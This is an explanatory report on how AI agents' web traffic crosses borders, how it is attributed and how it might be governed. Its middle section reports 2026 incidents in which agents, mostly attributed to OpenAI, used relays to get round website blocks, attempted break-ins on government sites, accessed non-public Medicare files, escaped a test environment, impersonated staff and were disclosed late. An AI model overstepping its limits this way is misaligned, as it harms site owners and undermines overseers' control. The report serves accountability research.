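# Governing cross-border traffic from autonomous AI agents

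## How an AI agent's traffic crosses a border

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. To book a hotel room, it may search, open a dozen pages, compare prices, fill in a form and pay. It does nearly all of this by sending requests over the internet and receiving responses, which together make up its traffic. Much of this traffic crosses national borders, because the people who use agents, the companies that run them and the websites they visit are often in different countries. Website owners want to know who is behind the requests and whether they may refuse them. Governments want to know what they can stop and who is accountable for an agent that does damage abroad. Incidents involving OpenAI raised the question of accountability in 2026.

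Agent traffic involves four roles. The developer is the company or group that made the AI model an agent runs on. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls its settings. The user is whoever gives the agent its instructions, and the destination site is the website or service that receives a request. One company often fills two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, makes the models behind its Dots agents and also runs the agents. A start-up may instead build its agent on another company's model. A hobbyist who downloads a model and runs an agent on a home computer is both operator and user, and the model's developer cannot see what the agent does.

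### Addresses, names and networks

Every machine on the internet sends and receives data through an IP address, a number that other machines use to send replies. The address a request appears to come from is its source address. Internet registries hand out addresses in blocks, and the holder of a block can use its addresses anywhere the holder has equipment, so the country a location database gives for an address is an informed guess.

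The networks that hold these blocks are called autonomous systems. Each is a network, or group of networks, under one organisation's control, and each has a number. For example, Amazon uses AS16509 for its cloud business, and AT&T's AS7018 includes a block of over 16 million addresses that AT&T has owned since 1983 (Cloudflare, 2025).

The domain name system (DNS) is a directory that turns domain names, such as example.com, into IP addresses. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption used for web addresses that begin with "https", hides the contents of a connection from everyone except the machines at its two ends. The networks that carry the connection can still see both IP addresses, the timing and the amount of data. They can usually see the domain name too, because browsers normally send it unencrypted when they open a connection.

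Relays and content delivery networks complicate this. A relay is a machine or service that passes a request on, so the destination site sees the relay's address instead of the sender's. Virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxies are relays. A content delivery network is a set of servers around the world that receive visitors' requests on behalf of other people's websites, answer many from stored copies and forward the rest. It normally has to decrypt the requests to do this. Cloudflare, an American company, runs one of the largest, with servers in 330 cities. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, 2026), Cloudflare's own report on AI and publishing, gives the share of the web behind its network as more than 20%.

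### One request, four countries

Suppose a user in Brazil asks an agent to book a room at a small hotel in Japan. The agent's operator runs its model in a data centre in the United States. The operator also rents a cloud browser, which is an ordinary web browser running on a server in Ireland.

The user's phone sends the instruction to the operator over a TLS connection. The operator's software passes it to the model, which generates a text command to open the hotel's booking page. A separate program, the browser in Ireland, carries out the command, so the model never connects to the hotel.

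The browser looks up the hotel's domain name. Because the hotel uses a content delivery network, the lookup returns the network's address, and the browser connects to the network's closest location, quite possibly in Dublin. The first leg of the web request may therefore not leave Ireland. The content delivery network decrypts the request and finds a source address belonging to a cloud company, the requested page, and the user-agent, a line of text in which a browser or bot identifies itself. It applies whatever rules the hotel has set. Then, since a booking page has to be fresh, it opens a second connection to the hotel's server in Japan. That server receives the content delivery network's address, usually with a note of the original Irish address.

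The page returns to Ireland the same way. The operator's software sends the page's text, or a screenshot, to the model in the United States, and the model produces the next command, such as choosing the dates or typing the guest's name. This loop may run dozens of times before anything appears on the phone in Brazil.

No connection in this chain runs from Brazil to Japan. Someone inspecting traffic at Japan's network boundary, where the country's networks exchange traffic with networks abroad, would see encrypted data from a content delivery network and no sign of the American model or the Brazilian user. (Which of the four countries makes the traffic "foreign" is a separate question.) The hotel learns the guest's name from the booking form, but nothing in the connection confirms it.

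| Party | What it can see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User's internet provider | The user's address; a connection to the operator; times and volumes | The instruction; the hotel |
| Operator | The user's account and address, the instruction, every command and every page | Very little, provided it keeps logs |
| Developer, if a separate company hosts the model | The text and screenshots going into the model, the commands coming out, the operator's account | The user's identity, unless the operator passes it on |
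| Cloud host | Which customer rented which machine and address, and when; where that machine connects | The user; the contents of pages |
| Networks in between | The two addresses of each connection, timing, volume, usually the domain name | Contents; whoever is behind the browser |
| Content delivery network | The whole request and response; the source address; that address's behaviour on other sites it serves | Who gave the instruction; where the model runs |
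| Destination site | The request, anything typed into its forms, usually the source address | Who gave the instruction; where the model runs |

Small changes in the set-up alter where the request appears to come from. Some agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, work inside a browser on the user's own computer. The request then leaves from a home connection in Brazil and looks much like any other customer's. An operator could also rent a relay in Osaka, and the hotel would see a domestic visitor. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) warns that its regional attack figures reflect where traffic appears to come from, and that attackers routinely route theirs through other regions.

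### Where someone can step in

There are five places along this path where a company, or a government giving orders to one, can control the traffic.

1. The developer or operator can refuse a task, restrict the sites an agent visits or switch it off before any request leaves. The operator is also the only party that normally has both the instruction and the resulting requests in front of it. A developer that hosts the model can cut off an operator; a developer that has published the model for download cannot.
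2. The cloud host can suspend a machine or close a customer's account, and it can do so without reading any traffic.
3. The networks in between can drop traffic to or from an address, a block of addresses or a domain name. This is blunt. Cloudflare found that Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud together originated a quarter of the world's bot traffic in 2025, and countless ordinary businesses run on the same two clouds.
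4. The content delivery network can examine each decrypted request and admit it, slow it down, test it or block it, for one website or for every website it serves.
5. The destination site can ask for a login or a payment, limit the rate of requests, or refuse them. It knows best what a given request would do, but a small hotel will probably leave the sorting to its content delivery network.

In the example, these five parties fall under at least three countries' laws. Japan can give orders to the hotel and to Japanese networks. It has much less power over a cloud host in Ireland or an operator in the United States, although the operator has the most complete view.

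### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Automated traffic is far older than AI agents. Search engines have long used crawlers, which fetch page after page to build an index. Price scrapers and password-guessing programs are also old, and all of these are called bots. AI companies have added training crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for building models. They have also added what HUMAN Security, a bot-detection vendor, calls AI scrapers, which fetch fresh information when a chatbot or search product needs it. HUMAN Security puts agents in a separate category for systems that navigate pages, complete forms and carry out transactions.

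Headlines about bots tend to omit these distinctions. On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history" and attributed this to the growth of agentic traffic. The figure behind the announcement covered only HTTP requests to HTML content, 57.2% of which came from bots (Hello Partner, 2026). HTTP is the protocol that browsers and bots use to request content on the web, and HTML is the page itself, without its images, scripts, fonts or video. On 20 May, Cloudflare (2026) had announced a content-type filter for its public chart of bot and human traffic.

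The filter makes a large difference because a person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts with each page, while many bots fetch only the page itself. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses the same Cloudflare data, puts bots at 34.79% of all requests in June. By that count, people still make far more requests than bots.

Bots had already made more page requests than humans before June. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a draft technical proposal, cites Cloudflare's 2025 review for the statement that over 50% of traffic is automated. The review's figures support that, but again only for HTML. According to PPC Land, humans made an average of 43.5% of HTML requests in 2025, non-AI bots 47.9%, Google's main crawler 4.5% and other AI bots 4.2%. A Cloudflare special report on the first quarter of 2026 then announced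 a bot majority in page requests, and it also presented this as a first.

| What Cloudflare counted | Period | Automated share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML requests | 2025 average | about 56.5% | PPC Land |
| HTML requests | 2 December 2025 | 53% | Cloudflare |
| HTML requests | early June 2026 | 57.2% | Hello Partner |
| All requests | July to September 2025 | 30.13% | TechnologyChecker |
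| All requests | July to September 2026 | 35.49% | TechnologyChecker |

The 2025 analysis and the 2026 chart may classify bots slightly differently, so the gap of less than one point between the 2025 average and June means little. Still, the June announcement seems to present an existing majority in a new way rather than report a new one. The rise in the share of all requests is better evidence of growth, though some of the rise may come from relabelling. TechnologyChecker noticed that the bot share jumped by about two points in the United States, Germany and Singapore on 24 September 2026, and suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated.

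Other companies' estimates differ. According to Fortune (2026), the French technology group Thales puts bots at 53% of traffic and dates the crossover to 2023; no provider sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to measure traffic. Thales counts traffic on the applications it defends, where bots concentrate.

None of these majorities consists of AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) treated all bot traffic as agent traffic, though it also quoted Prince's remark that the data was "a bit messy". Weiss and colleagues similarly write that "agent traffic" crossed a threshold, then give a figure for all non-human traffic. In their breakdown of crawler requests by purpose, 52% in June 2026 were for AI training. According to TechnologyChecker, page fetches prompted by a user's request made up 3.66% of AI crawling in the third quarter, and much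 of that is a chatbot looking up an answer without taking any further action.

Few direct counts of agents exist, and they come from companies that sell detection. The newest, *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026), covers 9.8 million website visitors over 30 days. It found that 0.2% were AI assistants browsing on someone's behalf, such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots, and 44% were bots. With the bots removed, agents made up 0.35% of visitors. This low figure is easier to believe because a seller of agent detection would gain from a higher one. HUMAN Security found that agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, itself only part of automated traffic, in December 2025, after growing 7,851% in a year from almost nothing. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a further rise of 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, based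 on data from DataDome, another detection company. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a much larger share, 13%, using data from the company 51Degrees, but that estimate covers AI bots in general.

Agents probably make up well under 1% of visits, though an unknown number are missing from the count. An agent in a cloud browser with a recognisable address is easy to spot, but one that runs in its user's own browser may be counted as human. Visits also understate activity, since an agent that opens a hundred pages can still be counted as one visitor.

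A few products dominate the agent traffic that detection companies recognise. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports from HUMAN Security's data for October 2026 that Muse alone sent 59% of agent requests, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%. The first of the five control points therefore lies largely with two American companies for recognised traffic. These figures are most likely to miss agents that people run for themselves under no declared name.

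It is even harder to say how much agent traffic crosses a border. The available country figures cover all bots, and mostly reflect where servers are. Cloudflare traced 40% of bot traffic in 2025 to the United States. An analysis by the proxy company Decodo, which PPC Land reported in 2026, put the US share at 53.5%. It also found that German and Dutch bot traffic was concentrated in Hesse and North Holland, which have far more data centres than their populations would suggest. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* reports that bots sent more than 90% of HTTP requests in tiny Gibraltar, one of the most extreme splits in Cloudflare's regional data for June 2026. In these statistics, the hotel booking would count as bot traffic from Ireland, not Brazil.

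## Tracing traffic to the party behind it: the 2026 OpenAI incidents

Attribution means finding the machine that sent a request, then the operator who controls that machine, and then the person, company or state that the law holds responsible. In the hotel booking, the content delivery network could find the machine, a server in Ireland, from its source address. To find the operator, the hotel would need the cloud host's customer records. A court might then have to decide whether the operator, the model's developer or the user in Brazil was liable, and under which country's law.

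A destination site rarely has evidence for more than the first of these steps. A series of incidents in 2026, many involving OpenAI's agents, showed how far others can trace the traffic.

### The incidents in order

Most of the agents were doing ordinary research, such as looking up a figure in a public database. When websites blocked or limited their requests, some agents tried to get around the restrictions, such as by using relays or making crude attempts to exploit security flaws. The public heard about most of this months later.

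The oldest traces come from urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address on request and records what it finds there. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) collected about 30,000 scans from the site that potentially came from AI agents, dating from November 2025 to September 2026. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, published their report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. The weakest evidence is from November, when there were bursts of requests for old theme-park statistics and Thai government data. The researchers are unsure whether the same agents sent them. They are more confident about the traffic from 6 March onwards, which began with a search for Thai drug-enforcement statistics.

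Activity grew in May. Agents left about 18,000 posts on the DSE Wiki, a German-language site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. TechSpot reports that some agents received questions that others had already answered there, so they could respond without doing the research.

In the same weeks, agents went further on several other sites. Some of these cases come from the urlquery scans. Others come from a second Transluce report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which also used records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. The Medicare case became known through OpenAI and the Australian government.

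| Date in 2026 | Site | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico digital library | Attempted break-in, no sign of success |
| 28 May | Data USA, a public data service | Attempted break-in, no sign of success |
| 28 May and 9 June | Library and Archives Canada | 899 requests, 13 with attack payloads; the attacks apparently failed |
| 17 June | US Department of Education, civil rights data | More than 200,000 requests, including a failed attack |
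| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Agent reached non-public files |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Attempted break-in, no sign of success |

The attacks were a tiny part of the traffic. The agents also probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five American states, sometimes against the sites' usage policies. Cable and colleagues found no case in these records of an agent obtaining information that was not already public.

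An agent did obtain such information from the Medicare portal, a website where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics about the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), an OpenAI research team was using an internal model to study public spending on medicine when the agent gained unauthorised access to the portal. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that the incident had affected any individual. Compton (2026), in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, reports that OpenAI's own review found no evidence of access to patient records.

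The failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the national health statistics agency, is a separate event from the Medicare portal breach, although accounts of the two overlap. Cable and colleagues thought that their finding likely overlapped with what Albanese had announced the same day, but Albanese's opening statement named only the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried the institute, failed, and then got into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The attempts in the urlquery scans came one or two days later, so agents may have tried the institute more than once, which would fit the rest of their behaviour.

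The public learned of the Medicare access on 24 September, almost 14 weeks after it happened. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email. OpenAI's statement that it notified Australian officials after discovering the activity is accurate, but it omits the gap of at least four weeks between the discovery and the notification.

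OpenAI had already reported on 21 July that one of its agents had escaped its test environment and compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. News of the wiki followed in early September. Days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had found unauthorised posts and other activity on other websites by agents that OpenAI had seemingly built.

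### Finding the machine

In many of these incidents, the destination site's log showed the source address of a relay such as urlquery or Arquivo.pt. The US Department of Education would therefore have seen a flood of requests from a web archive in Portugal. To trace the requests further back, it would have had to ask the archive for its connection logs, which the archive may have no duty to keep or to share with a foreign government department.

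However, outsiders would know much less without these relays, because anyone can look up many of the pages the two services have fetched, along with the full web address and time of each request. Cable and colleagues worked from these public copies, which show what an agent requested but not its connection to the relay. They therefore relied on content and timing to argue who sent the requests, and said little about which machines were involved.

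ICT Business reports that researchers traced about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits on the wiki to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other companies often use. Suppose, for illustration, that all of OpenAI's agents ran on Azure and that a fifth of everyone else's did. Tracing the edits to Azure would then multiply the odds that OpenAI was responsible by five, which is useful evidence but not proof. Microsoft could look up which customer had rented the machines, but a wiki moderator could only ask Microsoft for that information, and a foreign government would probably need to make a legal request.

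### Finding the operator

The wiki researchers had other clues, which TechSpot lists: account names in OpenAI's style, page fetches by ChatGPT, and visits from IP addresses that OpenAI owns. The account names and fetches are weak evidence, since anyone can choose an account name and any ChatGPT user can ask it to open a page. The visits from OpenAI's own addresses are stronger evidence, although a visit doesn't show that the visitor posted anything. Fortune (2026) also reports that the researchers saw evidence that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down.

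OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. Satter reported for Reuters that the company waited until after a Reuters story to discuss the "wiki incident" publicly. The confirmation gave researchers a sample of traffic from a known operator to compare with traffic beyond the wiki.

Cable and colleagues made that comparison for the three break-in attempts in the urlquery scans. They link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents by shared targets, tactics and timing, but do not make the same direct link for the University of New Mexico. Timing seems to be the strongest of this evidence. Use of a technique that appears in thousands of urlquery requests from mid-April collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. Unrelated operators would rarely stop on the same day, though they might well use the same free service or want the same statistics.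 But some similar traffic continued until at least 16 September, so either OpenAI had not stopped everything or somebody else's agents were behaving in much the same way.

The Department of Education requests contain a more direct clue, since more than 10,000 of them included a tag beginning with "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI. Of the tagged requests, 99.6% fit a question in DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark that tests how well AI systems research things on the web. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of racial harassment or bullying in 2017–18. These requests used the site's codes for that school year, that kind of bullying and those states.

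The match with the benchmark is strong evidence that the agents were answering its questions, since hardly anyone would want that combination of figures thousands of times in one day for any other reason. The match also suggests that nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. But it doesn't show who ran them, because Google publishes the questions and any company can test its agents on them.

The remaining evidence is the tag, which appears on roughly one request in twenty and which anybody could have typed. Deliberate impersonation seems unlikely, because in June the public had not yet heard of OpenAI's stray agents, and an impostor would have gained little from a label buried in the records of a Portuguese archive. A more serious possibility is that another organisation was testing one of OpenAI's models, and that either the model or the testers added the tag. In that case OpenAI would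 be the developer but not the operator. The tag alone cannot settle this, but the confirmed incidents from the same weeks still make OpenAI the most likely operator.

The evidence linking OpenAI to the Canadian case is weaker. The 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada sought divorce records from between 1905 and 1911. Cable and colleagues say they do not confidently attribute the attacks among these requests to OpenAI, though they point to similarities with traffic they have attributed to the company: use of the same Portuguese archive (Arquivo.pt) at about the same time, aggressive collection of obscure information, and probing for security flaws. These similarities make OpenAI a reasonable suspect, but anyone can use Arquivo.pt, and similar habits are much weaker evidence than a label in the requests or a shared stopping date.

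Other developers' agents have shown the same habits. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, an index of such cases, includes an October post on agents that tried to get round website restrictions during public benchmark runs, using the models MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5. Willison (2026) quotes a New York Times story about Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. If agents from at least five developers push past websites' limits while doing routine tasks, that behaviour does not identify the party behind the traffic.

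Another October post in Transluce's index describes searches of five historical newspaper archives through urlquery as a possible new agent task, with the model and operator unknown. Attribution is difficult partly because the task is new. Researchers could connect the attempt on the Australian institute to OpenAI because the wiki agents had shown an interest in the same site. A new task offers fewer such overlaps, which leaves researchers with the use of a free public service. Calling the searcher an agent is also a judgement, since a person with a script could run the same searches. The index also lists the model and operator as unknown for agents that used public web services to analyse a jazz recording for another benchmark question.

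*AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its website and impersonated its staff. They accessed no private data. The agents were part of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and the report names the outside evaluator involved, Trajectory Labs. The events seem similar to the Canadian case, in which agents also probed a website and got nothing private. But Epoch AI knows who can stop the agents and whom to ask about their instructions, the model they ran on and whether they tried other sites, while Library and Archives Canada has only a list of requests and a suspicion about who sent them.

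### Finding the party that the law holds responsible

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court or regulator needs a human, company or state to hold to account. The Medicare access should be the simplest case, because one company, OpenAI, made the model, ran the agent and gave it its task, and has admitted what happened. Even so, on 24 September Albanese could say only that the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. He also set up a taskforce to review the incident.

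Unauthorised access offences are hard to apply here because they generally depend on what a person knew and intended. According to Albanese, OpenAI's researchers wanted information about spending, and the agent got into the non-public files on its own. A prosecutor who had to prove that a person meant to enter the portal might find nobody who did. If recklessness were enough, the prosecutor would look at what OpenAI already knew about its agents when it gave this one access to the internet. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Information Age, and agents had been posting on the wiki for weeks by then. It would matter a great deal whether anyone at the company had noticed the posts by 18 June, and the answer is in OpenAI's internal records.

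Privacy law, the other body of Australian law that Sparke Helmore considers for intrusions by AI, is less useful here because the agent does not appear to have accessed any personal information.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one organisation develops a model and another runs it. OpenAI has described incidents at two outside organisations that were testing its models' hacking abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given the agents internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack. Tests at Irregular, a security company, were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error connected them. The institute has to defend its decision to connect the agents. Irregular made a mistake, and how much of the blame it shares with OpenAI may depend on their contract and on who was supposed to check the set-up.

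UK AISI's own account shows how easily a victim could name the wrong party. The institute examined 122 runs and found 19 cases, in 10 of the runs, in which an agent had acted outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. A website that received some of this traffic and correctly recognised the model from its style would have complained to Anthropic or OpenAI, although part of the British government was running the agents. When the operator is a government body, the international law of state responsibility also becomes relevant. At Albanese's press conference, a journalist asked whether a state actor was behind the Medicare access. Governments naturally ask this early on about any intrusion from abroad, but they can seldom answer it from the content of the requests.

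### What outsiders can establish without the operator's logs

Public records are good evidence of when requests were made and which sites they targeted. They sometimes reveal the task too, as the benchmark question did. They are much less useful for establishing motives or outcomes. Shortly before the attack on the Department of Education site, the agents sent a series of odd queries. Cable and colleagues write that the purpose of these queries is unclear without the agents' context and reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working through a task). OpenAI presumably has those traces if the agents were its own. The researchers also could not rule out successful break-ins, because agents may have used other services or private scans, which urlquery does not publish.

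For similar reasons, the figure of 30,000 scans doesn't measure how many requests stray agents sent. Some scans may have come from people or simple scripts, and an agent that connects directly to a website leaves no trace in urlquery's records. Cable and colleagues found three break-in attempts in those records, but not the one that succeeded, at the Medicare portal.

A destination site can trace traffic further than the public can if it checks its own logs. After the news about OpenAI, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its sites and found activity by the company's agents, including edits, according to a statement that Willison quotes. It had concentrated on agents that OpenAI operated, so it could easily have missed another company's. Services Australia's recorded response to the Medicare access began nearly three months after the access, on 11 September, when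 its staff read OpenAI's email. The agency then needed only a few days to confirm the vulnerability, so the delay seems to have come more from having no reason to look than from being unable to investigate.

Operators have the fullest records but do not necessarily read them in time. OpenAI took almost two months to document the Medicare access, which it found by reviewing old runs rather than through an alert at the time. It took this long partly because nobody can read billions of runs, so a company depends on automated searches for whatever it has thought to look for. Operators also decide what to disclose. In the statement Satter reports, OpenAI said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by its models.

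Outside reviewers can reduce this dependence if they get enough access. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Fortune, OpenAI set the terms. The reviewers had a few days in its offices and could examine roughly one week of events, which left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week. They could test OpenAI's account of the breach, but their scope was too narrow to establish what else the company's agents had been doing that summer, and it excluded the wiki and Medicare incidents.

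The Medicare case allows a different check, because the operator and the destination site both have records of the same event. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back. Services Australia also said that the agent had written files there. The government can therefore confirm that the agent wrote files without relying on OpenAI's account, but it has no similar check on what instructions the agent received or how many other websites it tried first.

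## What makes an agent foreign

A government that wants to treat foreign agents differently from domestic ones has to decide what makes an agent foreign. A passport normally settles this for a person, but an agent has no nationality, and the machines and parties behind it may be in several countries. A rule could go by the location of the source address, of the computer running the agent or of the model. It could also go by the nationality of the developer, operator or user or, for a company, by its seat, which is the country where it has its registered or head office.

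These six tests often give different results. The hotel booking reached Japan from an address and a computer in Ireland, with a model and an operator in the United States and a user in Brazil. Japan would consider it foreign on every one of these counts, but they would give three different countries of origin.

### What each test is good for

The computer running the agent is the one that carries out the model's commands, such as the server in Ireland.

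| Test | Who can observe it | How reliably | Aims it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the source address | Destination site, content delivery network, networks in between | Well for an ordinary home or office connection; badly if there is a relay | Security, when an attack has to stop at once |
| Location of the computer running the agent | Operator, cloud host | Well from the host's records; otherwise a guess | Security investigations, data protection |
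| Location of the model | Whoever hosts the model | Well for the host; the site cannot see it | Data protection |
| Seat of the developer | Operator, sometimes the public | Well for a branded product; otherwise a guess from behaviour | Security rules on building and testing models, retaliation |
| Seat of the operator | Cloud host, or a developer that hosts the model | Only as well as they check their customers | Security, consumer protection, tax, retaliation |
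| Nationality or residence of the user | Operator, or a site that requires a login | Only as well as they check their users | Consumer protection, tax, data protection |

The aims lead to different tests because they concern different parties. Consumer law protects the buyer, so the buyer's home country matters more than the server's. Data protection law can depend on where both the people and the machines are. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and it also restricts sending personal data abroad. An agent's operator could come under both rules in a single task, because the agent sends the text of each page to wherever the model runs. A government retaliating in a trade dispute would target the other country's companies, and would gain little by penalising a data centre in a third country such as Ireland.

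Agents can also make a location test unreliable, even if it works tolerably well for people. EU value-added tax on digital services depends on where the customer lives, and a seller may use the customer's IP address as one piece of evidence. If a customer in Brazil buys through an agent whose browser runs in Ireland, the address is evidence that the customer lives in Ireland.

A company's seat can be in a different country from the people who control it. DW reports on a study of VPN services which found that Chinese nationals in China controlled three supposedly Singaporean companies. These companies would count as Singaporean under a rule based on seat but Chinese under one based on control. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the EU, the United States and China as developing incompatible rules for AI, so an operator active in all three may have to satisfy several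 definitions at once rather than choose the most convenient one.

### Finding the country of an address

The source address is the only one of the six that a site can look up for every request. Companies such as MaxMind and IPinfo compile databases that assign a location to each range of addresses. They can start from registration records, which usually give the country of the organisation that holds a range. They can also use geofeeds, files in which holders publish where they use their addresses.

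A database company can check these statements by sending a signal to an address from a machine in a known place and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the replying machine is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several places narrow the area.

*WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) found that over 98% of the address blocks it examined were consistent with their registration records, although it measured locations only by world region. The African registry's records stand out because organisations outside its region hold nearly 15% of its blocks of IPv4 addresses, the older and scarcer kind.

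Geofeeds are messier. *Geoflaw* (Gasser, 2026) counted more than 5,000 of them and found that one in five of the downloadable ones broke the standard format. About 3,800 address blocks appeared in more than one feed with conflicting locations. The holder of a block can also name a country where it has no machine. IPinfo, which sells location data and so has an interest in showing that self-reporting is unreliable, identified 38 countries where at least one VPN service claimed a presence but its measurements found no VPN presence at all.

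For ordinary connections, the finished databases usually identify the right country. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with about 37,000 observations from known locations in 175 countries. Each database put fewer than 1% in the wrong country, though two placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. The databases were much less accurate within countries, with median errors of 3–16 kilometres on fixed lines and 179–207 kilometres on mobile networks, where a single range of addresses may serve customers across a wide area. *Proximity Features* (2026), a paper on personalisation at Airbnb, similarly reports about 80% agreement on the city, with roughly 15% of addresses mapping to different places on different days.

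The country figure is probably too optimistic for agents. Nabi and colleagues excluded addresses that appeared at several locations, to remove likely VPNs and shared connections, and did not test cloud servers as a separate group. Many agents use these kinds of connection. Better databases would not solve the problem, since even a perfect one would locate only the relay.

An agent's IP address can point to a different country from its user's. In an experiment in France, described in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six agents to decoy websites they had built. ChatGPT Agent always arrived from Cloudflare's infrastructure in the EU. The cloud versions of BrowserUse and Skyvern arrived through American home connections, each using about 35 networks. A website that relied on IP addresses would have classified ChatGPT Agent as European,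 although an American company runs it, and treated the researchers' BrowserUse and Skyvern traffic as coming from American households. *FP-Agent* (2026), another study of browsing agents, concludes that agents running on a user's own computer cannot be told apart from people by IP address and user-agent.

### Home connections for rent

BrowserUse and Skyvern were using residential proxies. A residential proxy relays other people's requests through a device in somebody's home, such as a phone, router or smart TV, using the household's internet connection. According to the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), customers can choose the country, state and city they appear to be in, and the householder may look responsible for whatever those customers do.

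Some householders agree to let their devices act as proxies, often by accepting an app's terms. Bright Data, a data-collection company, recruits devices with their users' consent and advertises more than 400 million home IP addresses, as the security researcher buchodi describes in *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node* (2026). Other networks use malware, or devices that leave the factory with the proxy software installed.

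AI companies appear to be a large source of demand. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) cites analysts' estimates that the market has grown from under $100 million to $2–3 billion in five years, largely because AI companies collect training data. Source, the company behind five large data-scraping brands, says that AI agents have quadrupled demand (Amir, *Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands*, 2026). Both companies have reason to stress the growth, since Nokia sells defences and Source sells data collection. However, the French experiment is independent evidence that some agents routinely use these networks.

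Prices indicate how much a domestic appearance is worth. Nokia reports that customers pay up to $95 to lease one American home IP address for two weeks, compared with $0.30 for an Eastern European one.

Even a government address can relay outside traffic. The detection company Layer3 Intel bought ordinary proxy access without requesting a particular network. Its *Residential Proxies Detected on White House Network* (2026) reports that the company's requests left through the network of the Executive Office of the President 236 times in 30 days. The company suspects that somebody there regularly uses an infected device. A foreign agent using the same proxy services could therefore have appeared to be browsing from the White House.

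Some IP addresses that appear to belong to homes do not. Ukrainian internet providers, short of money during the war, leased out blocks of addresses. Proxy companies had AT&T announce some of these blocks as part of its own network, so the addresses looked like those of AT&T's broadband or mobile customers. In 2025 AT&T began requiring companies with this arrangement to announce their blocks under their own network numbers, which made the blocks easier to recognise. Madory found in *From Ukraine to the Cloud* that AT&T stopped announcing the Ukrainian blocks in October and that many moved straight to another American network, Windstream.

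Google and the U.S. authorities acted against several proxy networks in 2026. In January, Google took down IPIDEA's online storefront and took its operators to court (Google, *Here's how we disrupted a massive, malicious proxy network*, 2026). Google had seen more than 550 threat groups use the network in one week, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia (Help Net Security, *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*, 2026). In March, the U.S. Justice Department led an international operation against SocksEscort, which infected home and small-business routers and had offered about 369,000 IP addresses since 2020 (U.S. Justice Department, 2026).

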